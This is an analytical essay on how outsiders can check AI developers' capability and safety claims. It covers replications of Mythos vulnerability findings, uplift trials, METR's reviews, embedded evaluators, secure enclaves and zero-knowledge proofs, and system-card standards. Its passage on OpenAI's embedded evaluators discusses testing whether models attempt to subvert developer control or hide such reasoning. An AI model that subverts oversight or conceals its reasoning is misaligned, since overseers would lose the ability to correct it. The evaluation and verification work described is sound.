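About a thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Anthropic described a few patched flaws in detail, but it withheld details of the unpatched ones and gave no overall rate of false alarms.

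Two security companies soon tried the patched examples on models that anyone could use. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports tests by AISLE, a company that sells a system for finding and fixing flaws and is unrelated to AISI. AISLE took two of Anthropic's examples, from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, extracted the function that contained each flaw, and sent it with some background information to eight mostly small, cheap models. Each model replied once, without tools. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw.

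After publication, an outsider named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then tested the models on both versions of the code, mostly three times per model.

| Model | Flagged the vulnerable FreeBSD code | Recognised the repaired code as safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
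| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 of 1 | – | C+ |

The control makes the first result less impressive. In the repeated runs, the models flagged the vulnerable code every time, but they also raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs (68 per cent) on the repaired code. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 (1/0.68). For Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b the ratio is 1, because they flagged both versions every time. Their explanations of the real flaw were largely correct, which is some evidence of capability, but someone using them to search for unknown flaws would have to check every alarm. In a program with 10,000 safe functions, a 68 per cent false-alarm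 rate would produce 6,800 false alarms.

GPT-OSS-120b did well throughout, and its results are the strongest evidence for AISLE's view that cheap models can do much of this work. However, the prompt for the harder flaw, in OpenBSD, told the models to consider the comparison on which that flaw depends. Fort acknowledges such hints and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve when searching without them.

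The other company gave its models less help. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent. Each model ran three times on each of five examples. Vidoc named the file that contained the flaw. The model then divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk, with access to other files.

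Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw all three times, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. At least one model therefore matched Anthropic's finding in three of the five examples, which is less than the title suggests. Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms came from the rest of each file. It divided the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, only one of which contained the flaw.

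### When the help is removed

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how much the narrowing had helped. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each made eight attempts on the whole file and eight on the single function. The table shows the two that Vidoc also used. A Semgrep run counts here as a success if the model gave the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw works.

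| Flaw and model | Vidoc: file in chunks | Semgrep: whole file | Semgrep: single function |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 (1 complete) |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 (none complete) |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in 3 out of 3 attempts in Vidoc's test, but in 0 out of 8 when Semgrep gave it the whole file. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split this extreme would occur once in 165 times. The companies marked answers differently, which may explain some of the gap, but Vidoc also split the file into chunks, which probably explains more. Semgrep's results improved sharply when it narrowed the task to one function.

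*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critical essay by a security tester, reports that models "still mostly failed" in Semgrep's test even when given the single function. That is harsher than Semgrep's tables, where both models in the table above gave at least a partial explanation every time.

The whole-file failures are weaker evidence about Mythos Preview than they seem, because Semgrep had no access to that model and couldn't run the same test on it. After 0 successes in 8 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD and doesn't say how many found the old flaw. If Mythos Preview found it once in a thousand runs, it would almost certainly have failed Semgrep's eight-run test as well.

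AISLE responded to the complaint that the models had been given help by building a scanner that searches entire codebases. Its *System Over Model* claims that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using very small models, without anyone pointing them to the function. According to the critical essay, AISLE makes no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw. Anthropic had called the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD one quite subtle, so the rebuilt test reached the easier case first.

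### A claim about Mythos and a claim about every other model

Because nobody ran Mythos Preview, these tests are a poor check on whether Anthropic had told the truth, although many readers took them as one.

Suppose a reader doubts that Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw by itself, and a second team then finds it with Opus 4.6, which can do so 60 per cent of the time (an invented figure). That rate is the same whether or not Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is accurate, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, and the reader's odds should not change. If anything, they should rise slightly, because it is easier to believe that a newer model found the flaw if an older one can.

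Another model's success can count heavily against the claim that only Mythos Preview has the ability. Another model might succeed 5 per cent of the time if that claim were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, so a success would be 12 times as likely if the claim were false. But that ratio applies only if the other model does the same task. If the team gives it the function containing the flaw, a model that could never have searched the whole codebase might still spot the flaw half the time, which lowers the ratio to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

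Neither Vidoc nor AISLE tested the ability that worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the model's capacity to turn flaws into working attacks and chain them together. Carlini and colleagues report one comparison in which Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Vidoc did not attempt a full exploit. AISLE asked its models how they would overcome a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in FreeBSD. None proposed the same solution, but several proposed others, which AISLE did not test. Anthropic had also said a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so Vidoc's success in finding some with Opus 4.6 hardly contradicts that claim.

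Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and drew a similar distinction. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), mostly on exploit development. It found it unclear how much the model had improved at discovering flaws. Companies with access to the model reported many more serious flaws in April and May, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and earlier models might have found as many for the same money. On the heavily audited curl library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

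AISI's own tests and these reports from users of Mythos Preview are better evidence about the model than any rebuild on another model. They still don't establish that its capabilities are unique, because that requires giving an older model the same budget and code.

The parties to this dispute have commercial interests in it. AISLE and Vidoc argue that the valuable part is the system around the model, and both sell such systems. Semgrep, whose business is conventional scanning, found that models do better when conventional software first picks out the suspicious code. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is uniquely capable. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE replicated "many" of Anthropic's examples, although AISLE's first article covers two. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote that piece, apparently advises AISLE, according to the critical essay. These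 interests don't make the results false, but they are a reason to trust the tables more than the headlines. AISLE deserves credit for publishing its full transcripts, which let others see the hints.

### Planning help and laboratory work

In biology, an independent trial may not test the same claim as the developer's. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial of whether its model helped people with planning, as part of assessing the risk of biological weapons. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published an independent trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work. On the trial's main outcome, 5.2 per cent of participants with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

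Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a common measure for such trials, which Anthropic has also used:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means the AI made no difference. For the laboratory trial, U is 5.2/6.6, or 0.79. These percentages match 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With only nine successes in all, the usual approximation gives a wide 95 per cent interval, from about 0.2 to 2.8.

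That is fairly good evidence against a fivefold improvement, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of the smallest effect a safety study might need to detect. It is much weaker evidence against a twofold improvement, because if AI help had truly doubled the 6.6 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The laboratory result is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

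The laboratory trial also can't directly contradict Anthropic's planning result. A model can help someone write a better plan without helping them carry it out, in which case both results would be correct. Even if the laboratory group had done much better with AI, that wouldn't have fully confirmed Anthropic's result, because its marking of the plans could still have been faulty.

The two results do bear on the broader claim that AI makes a novice more likely to succeed overall. Suppose that planning and laboratory work are independent steps, and that AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 20 to 40 per cent (invented figures). If the laboratory success rates of 6.6 per cent without AI and 5.2 per cent with it are taken at face value, the chance of succeeding at both steps rises from 1.3 per cent (0.20 × 0.066) to 2.1 per cent (0.40 × 0.052). That is an increase of more than half, because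 the null result in the laboratory doesn't cancel the gain in planning. However, the gain could vanish if everyone who plans badly would also have failed in the laboratory.

A combined trial could have the same novices write a plan and then do the laboratory work, to test whether people with better plans also do better in the laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly want researchers to show that any safe stand-in for a dangerous task predicts performance on closely related tasks before they rely on it. They also want a third group in which the AI works alone, to show whether people add anything to its answers. Such a group is easy to arrange for a written plan but nearly impossible for laboratory work.

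Existing studies of this kind, including Anthropic's, have been criticized for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Rebuilding the planning trial would also be difficult because it would require the marking scheme, and a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan nearly amounts to the plan itself.

### What the second team needs to know

| Second team | What the original disclosed | What the second team had to guess | Model it ran | Claim the outcome bears on |
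|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohlf | Flaws, tools and framework, but no prompt, code or transcripts | The prompt, and whether the agent had copied public exploits | GPT-4, on one flaw | GPT-4 can exploit a flaw from its description alone |
| AISLE (Fort) | The method in outline and a few patched flaws | The exact prompt, and how much narrowing a fair test allows | Eight mostly small models | Other models can recognise the flaws in isolated code |
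| Vidoc Security | The same | The exact prompt, and how a full search would reach the file | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Other models can find the flaws in a named file |
| Semgrep | The same | The exact prompt, and how many runs to allow | Five models | The same, with no further narrowing |
| Hong and colleagues | The planning trial's general design | Nothing, since they designed their own trial | Models from mid-2025 | AI helps novices with laboratory work |

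Some of these gaps were cheap to close. Stating the number of attempts, the access to the internet and the result for each task would have answered most of the questions about the GPT-4 study without revealing the prompt. Anthropic could have reported how many of its thousand runs found the OpenBSD flaw and how many false alarms the checking stage let through. (Formal checklists now ask for many of these items.)

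The most useful addition to a published description would be the score of an older public model, which a second team could use to calibrate its version of the test. Anthropic supplied one for the Firefox exploits, where Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If Opus 4.6 succeeds fifty times on a rebuilt version over the same number of attempts, that version is much easier than Anthropic's. If it succeeds two or three times, the prompts probably differ in ways that matter little. The comparison score has to be above zero, because even the worst agent could match a score of zero. Fang and colleagues published scores for nine other models, but all of them were zero.

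Even when the description is complete, the published answer can leak into the rebuild through the choice of file or function, a hint in the prompt, or weeks of adjusting the prompt until the known flaw appears. It can also leak through the marking. Semgrep's automatic scoring gave full marks to a DeepSeek answer that contained all the right keywords but concluded that the code was safe, an error Semgrep noticed and flagged. Rebuilds also get worse with age, because later models' training data may include descriptions of the flaw.

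A blind design would prevent most of these leaks. Someone outside the team would prepare a set of files, some with the flaw and some with it repaired, and withhold the answer key until the team had finalized its prompts and submitted its answers. A model that reports a flaw in every file would score no better than chance.

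## Checking a result while the model and the test stay secret

Withholding an answer key protects a test only until the second team has finished. Many developers want their material protected permanently, and some outside testers want to keep their questions hidden from the developer. A reviewer can still check a result by reading the original records in confidence, or a machine can run the test without revealing either side's material to the other.

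### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability, one of the company's danger thresholds. Its researchers tried the retraining themselves, in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. METR reviewed this work and published its account in October 2025.

OpenAI required that recommendations concern elicitation or extra evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

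METR received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the retraining data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a different OpenAI model on which the researchers had already tried the method. It then met the researchers to ask questions. For the later experiments on the released model, gpt-oss-120b, METR says it relied on the published paper and OpenAI's explanations, so it seems to have had little more information about those experiments than any reader of the paper.

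Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a fault in ProtocolQA could have changed how OpenAI classified a model. METR asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and retested all the models.

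| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI puts the number it adopted at 9. METR classed one more recommendation as partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High was probably the most important of the 17 recommendations. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It showed METR neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to draw out dangerous abilities, but not whether the resulting scores should have counted as High.

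METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the thresholds. METR complied and said that its conclusions had not changed. It also disclosed the removal, so readers know that OpenAI had something removed, though not what the draft said about thresholds.

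Outsiders can also try the retraining themselves, because the weights of gpt-oss-120b are public. For a closed model, the public might have only the review.

### When the reviewer disagrees

A favourable review is weak evidence if the reviewer would have approved anything. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 did not all reach the same conclusion, which is reassuring.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and thought that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section on automated AI research, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research,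 which had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could find these faults by reading, without running the model. It has since updated the May review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read both a private and the public version of the report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone with only the public version would have had trouble discovering this understatement.

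METR published a broader study on the same day, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

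Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up. That seems a fair reason to withhold the causes of the acceleration, but a weaker one for withholding its size. KSL reports that the redactions also limited METR's more detailed estimates.

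McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is only weak confirmation, because he and METR drew on the same internal data and would share any bias in it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

How much a reviewer may disclose about redactions varies widely. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report after a three-week pilot there that summer, but published only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose the redactions. A short statement about redactions is almost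 no burden to a developer, and without one a reader can't tell a complete summary from a selective one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models in training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

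Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo says tests on the final snapshot couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators could also help with ordinary capability scores by finding out things that outsiders who only query the model can't see: how many times the developer ran a test, which runs it left out, and whether it released the same snapshot it tested.

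Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up an objection in its title. Access gives an evaluator a chance to find problems, but a reader also needs to know what the evaluator looked for and what would have counted against the developer. A reader told only that six experts spent four months on site and saw nothing alarming cannot know whether they searched thoroughly.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, proposing that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims and report publicly. The crossword developer might claim that no prompt it tried got the March snapshot through more than half of the unseen puzzles. A log of a run with 14 completed grids out of 25 would refute this, whereas a claim that testing was "rigorous" is too vague for any log to refute. If the developer alone chooses the claims,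 it can choose ones that are easy to defend and leave out the one that matters.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work at the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
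- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One clear example would falsify the third claim, but verifying it is much harder. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempt, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the company's models had worked through a million sessions, a thousand could still contain an attempt. An automatic search can cover all the sessions, but then the conclusion depends on how many attempts it misses.

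Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in the summer. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

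Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo itself describes its access as "scoped". Of the other three organisations, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

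These agreements had set terms but produced no findings when Mowshowitz wrote about them on 28 November. Apollo's four months would end around mid-March 2027 if they began with the announcement. The pilots concentrate on how models behave and whether safeguards work. OpenAI has not announced that any of the four will check a published score for biological or hacking ability, so even excellent reports may leave those scores unconfirmed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

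Payment is another difficulty. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with AI developers and to accept no reward that depends on their findings. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for now but wants pooled or government funding in the long term. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has criticized two Anthropic reports, which is some evidence against that worry.

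### A test that neither side can read

A record review requires at least one outsider to see the secrets. Charnock and colleagues point to secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs as technologies that might avoid this. They cite Trask and colleagues (2024) on enclaves, and South and colleagues (2024) and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) on zero-knowledge proofs.

Both technologies depend on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. If the developer publishes the hash of the March weights, it can't later pass off the May weights as the March ones, because their hash would differ. Nobody can recover the weights from the published hash, which cryptographers call a commitment.

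Someone can recover a short secret from its hash by trying every possibility. Suppose a tester commits to an answer key for 25 multiple-choice questions with four options each. There are 4²⁵ possible keys, or about 10¹⁵, and a machine that hashes a trillion keys a second could try them all in about 19 minutes. To prevent this, the tester adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeps the number secret.

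A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is in it. With the crossword test, a run would go like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that contains the harness, the settings and the scorer. Each builds it from the source code and checks that they get the same hash.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the March weights. The tester publishes a hash of the puzzles and answer key.
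3. The computer loads the program into the enclave. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation. It also contains a new encryption key, which the program has just created inside the enclave, and a random number from each side, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. Both sides check the signature and compare the program's hash with their own.
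5. The developer encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the puzzles, so that only the program inside the enclave can read them.
6. The program decrypts both files and hashes them. If either hash differs from the published one, it stops. Otherwise it runs the test.
7. The program releases the score with the hashes of the weights, the test and the program itself, signs the whole statement, and erases everything else.

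The developer never sees the tester's puzzles and keeps the model's weights secret from the tester. A score out of 25 has only 26 possible values, so it reveals fewer than 5 bits of information about either secret.

The program should also prevent selective reporting. Suppose a model completes each of the 25 puzzles half the time. In a single run, it has a 21 per cent chance of scoring 10 or lower. If the developer can run the test five times and publish only the lowest score, that chance rises to 70 per cent, and the published score will still carry a valid signature. Numbering the runs and publishing a record of each one, including any that stopped early, would reveal the selection.

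The enclave also hides the transcripts, so it would have signed the crossword score of 60 per cent without revealing that three of the 15 successes came from a stray answer file. The program could release a hash of the transcripts with the score and save an encrypted copy. In a dispute, a reviewer whom both sides trust could read the copy and use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it. But this again requires a trusted outsider, at least for disputed cases.

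Hacking tests are harder to fit into an enclave than question sets. AISI's simulated networks consist of many machines that respond to the model. If those machines stay outside the enclave, the attestation covers the messages that went in and out but not whether the network worked as described. Whoever controls the network could make an attack easier or impossible. Putting the whole network inside would solve this, but both sides would then have a much larger program to inspect.

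The attestation is also only as trustworthy as the chip. Security researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial chips, and someone with such a key could falsely attest that a program had run. The developer's own data centre is therefore a poor place for the machine if the developer is under suspicion. A neutral host would be better, but the developer would then have to trust the chip to keep the model's weights secret from that host.

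In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought both technologies probably needed to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone could use them reliably at scale. For example, all parties to an enclave still had to be online at the same time.

### Proving a score with mathematics

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test on its own machines and then produces a file that others can use to verify a statement such as "the weights with this hash scored 12 out of 25 on the test with this hash". The file reveals nothing else about the weights or the test, and the method doesn't depend on a trusted chip.

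Many designs work roughly as follows. The developer rewrites the computation as a list of equations between whole numbers, covering the hashing of the weights, every calculation in the model and the marking of the answers. It records every intermediate value, encodes the values as polynomials, and commits to them. Two polynomials built from these values are identical if and only if every equation holds.

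The verifier only needs to compare the polynomials at one random point, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With a degree of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) and 2²⁵⁵ points to choose from, a false proof would have a negligible chance of passing, at most 2⁻²¹⁵. The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that their values at the chosen point reveal nothing about the weights.

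Producing the proof is slow, although checking it can be quick. A language model performs roughly one multiplication per active parameter for each token. At AISI's budget of 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones, a model with 100 billion active parameters would perform about 10¹⁹ multiplications. A machine that could prove a billion multiplications a second (an invented figure) would need more than 300 years to prove that attempt. A quiz of 1,000 questions at 500 tokens each would be far easier, taking a thousand such machines about 14 hours.

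Shortcuts can reduce the work. One can check that matrices A and B multiply to give C by picking a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) equals Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. The developer must still run the model and commit to a huge number of intermediate values.

Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers, so the developer usually has to round the model's weights and calculations first. The model in the proof then differs slightly from the one customers use. This may have little effect on capability, since the compressed and original versions of Llama scored similarly on benchmarks, but the developer should measure the difference.

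Whoever builds an ordinary proof needs both the weights and the questions. This works for a developer that wants to prove to the public its model's score on its own secret test, but AISI would have to give its questions to the developer. An enclave is the more natural choice when two parties need to keep secrets from each other.

### What a verified score leaves open

If the crossword developer runs its own test in an enclave, or proves its score, and releases no transcripts, the check exposes fewer kinds of error than a record review does. But it can expose misreporting without relying on the developer to hand over genuine logs.

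| Error | Would a record review expose it? | Would a verified run of the developer's own test expose or prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Yes, if the reviewer gets complete and genuine logs | Yes, if every run is on record |
| Chance | Partly, by showing how many runs there were | No, unless there are more runs |
| Coding slip | Yes, if the reviewer reads the code or recalculates the score | Only slips made outside the program |
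| Flawed tasks | Yes, if the reviewer knows the subject | No |
| Weak elicitation | Often, though the reviewer can't try a better prompt | No |
| Faulty scorer | Yes, if the reviewer reads the answers | No |
| Wrong threat model | Perhaps, if it is in scope | No |

The value of verifying a score therefore depends on how much the reader distrusts the developer. In the earlier example, a reader gives a 0.30 probability to a dangerous capability, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the model has the capability. An honest negative result lowers the probability to 0.097. If the reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer would have reported a negative regardless of the actual result, the reported negative lowers the probability only to 0.13, and verification then lowers it to 0.097. If the reader thinks that chance is 50 per cent, verification lowers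 the probability from 0.22 to 0.097. In both cases, lowering it further would require new evidence about the model.

An enclave can supply that evidence if the outside team loads its own puzzles, harness and scorer into it. The run is then a new test of the same snapshot, and the attestation adds assurance that the developer supplied the weights it had committed to.

Weak elicitation is especially easy to conceal in a result with a valid signature. The crossword developer could put its first prompt in the program, leave out two weeks of improvements, and get a genuine attestation of a score near 30 per cent when the model can reach about 60. The tester could object while the two sides are settling on the program, but only if it knows a better prompt exists.

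Verifying a result doesn't make the test more relevant. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. A proof fixes those settings exactly, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the test, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in a real laboratory or on a defended network.

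A commitment also doesn't show that customers use the committed model. The developer could commit to a weakened copy, test it and sell the original. To rule this out, the developer would have to run the service customers use in enclaves too, and the enclaves would have to attest that they had loaded weights with the published hash. If the claim concerned the whole product, the attestation would also need to cover the system prompt, tools and filters. Without attestation, outsiders can only compare the model's answers statistically, which can miss small substitutions.

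If an exact match were required, even a harmless last-minute fix would break the link between the tested snapshot and the released one, because changing a single digit in the weights gives a completely different hash. The developer would then have to run the test again or argue that the change was too small to matter, as OpenAI did for o1.

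## What reporting standards and laws ask for

Most readers rely on the model report, also called a system card, that a developer publishes with a new model, because they never see an enclave's signed score or a reviewer's private notes. Researchers have surveyed what these reports contain and drawn up standards for writing them, and some governments now require parts of them.

### What developers disclose

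Developers run most of the tests in their model reports themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified which organisation ran each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards. It found that 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards. The count excludes any outside tests that developers chose not to cite.

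Developers also differ in which version of a model they test. A pre-mitigation test uses a version that refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation test uses one with refusal training or filters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares safety reports from six companies.

| Company and model | Pre-mitigation results | Post-mitigation results |
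|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief check of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Meta published only one sentence about its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. It reported no meaningful help to malicious users and didn't identify the version tested. Anthropic didn't say how often its "low-refusal" version still refused.

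In a small survey from March 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation versions of models, perhaps because they couldn't get the pre-mitigation ones. A low outside score would then have shown little about whether a developer's pre-mitigation score was right. AISI has since tested several models for hacking ability with the filters off, so this gap in outside testing has narrowed in at least that field.

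The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines what happens after an outside team reports a problem. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of the findings as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

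A response counted only if the company published it and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a fault would look the same as one that ignored it, so the true share of ignored findings could be well below 86 per cent. Quiet fixes also make confirmation harder, because a second team that cannot reproduce the fault may wrongly conclude that the first team made a mistake.

Companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, promise little outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them on many criteria, including whether outsiders would replicate the company's risk assessments. On that criterion, Anthropic scored highest at 50 per cent, five companies scored zero, and the median was 10 per cent. These scores may be generous, because a company can also earn credit by outsourcing the whole assessment, which produces a single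 result that nobody has confirmed.

All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company's practice can be better. For example, METR, an outside evaluator, has published criticism of two Anthropic reports.

### What a full report would contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard gives only preliminary guidance on trials with human participants. A grader awards one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria.

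| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which model version the developer tested, with which safeguards and techniques |
| Performance | 3 | The uncertainty, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
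| Baseline | 5 | How the developer recruited a human comparison group and how well it did |
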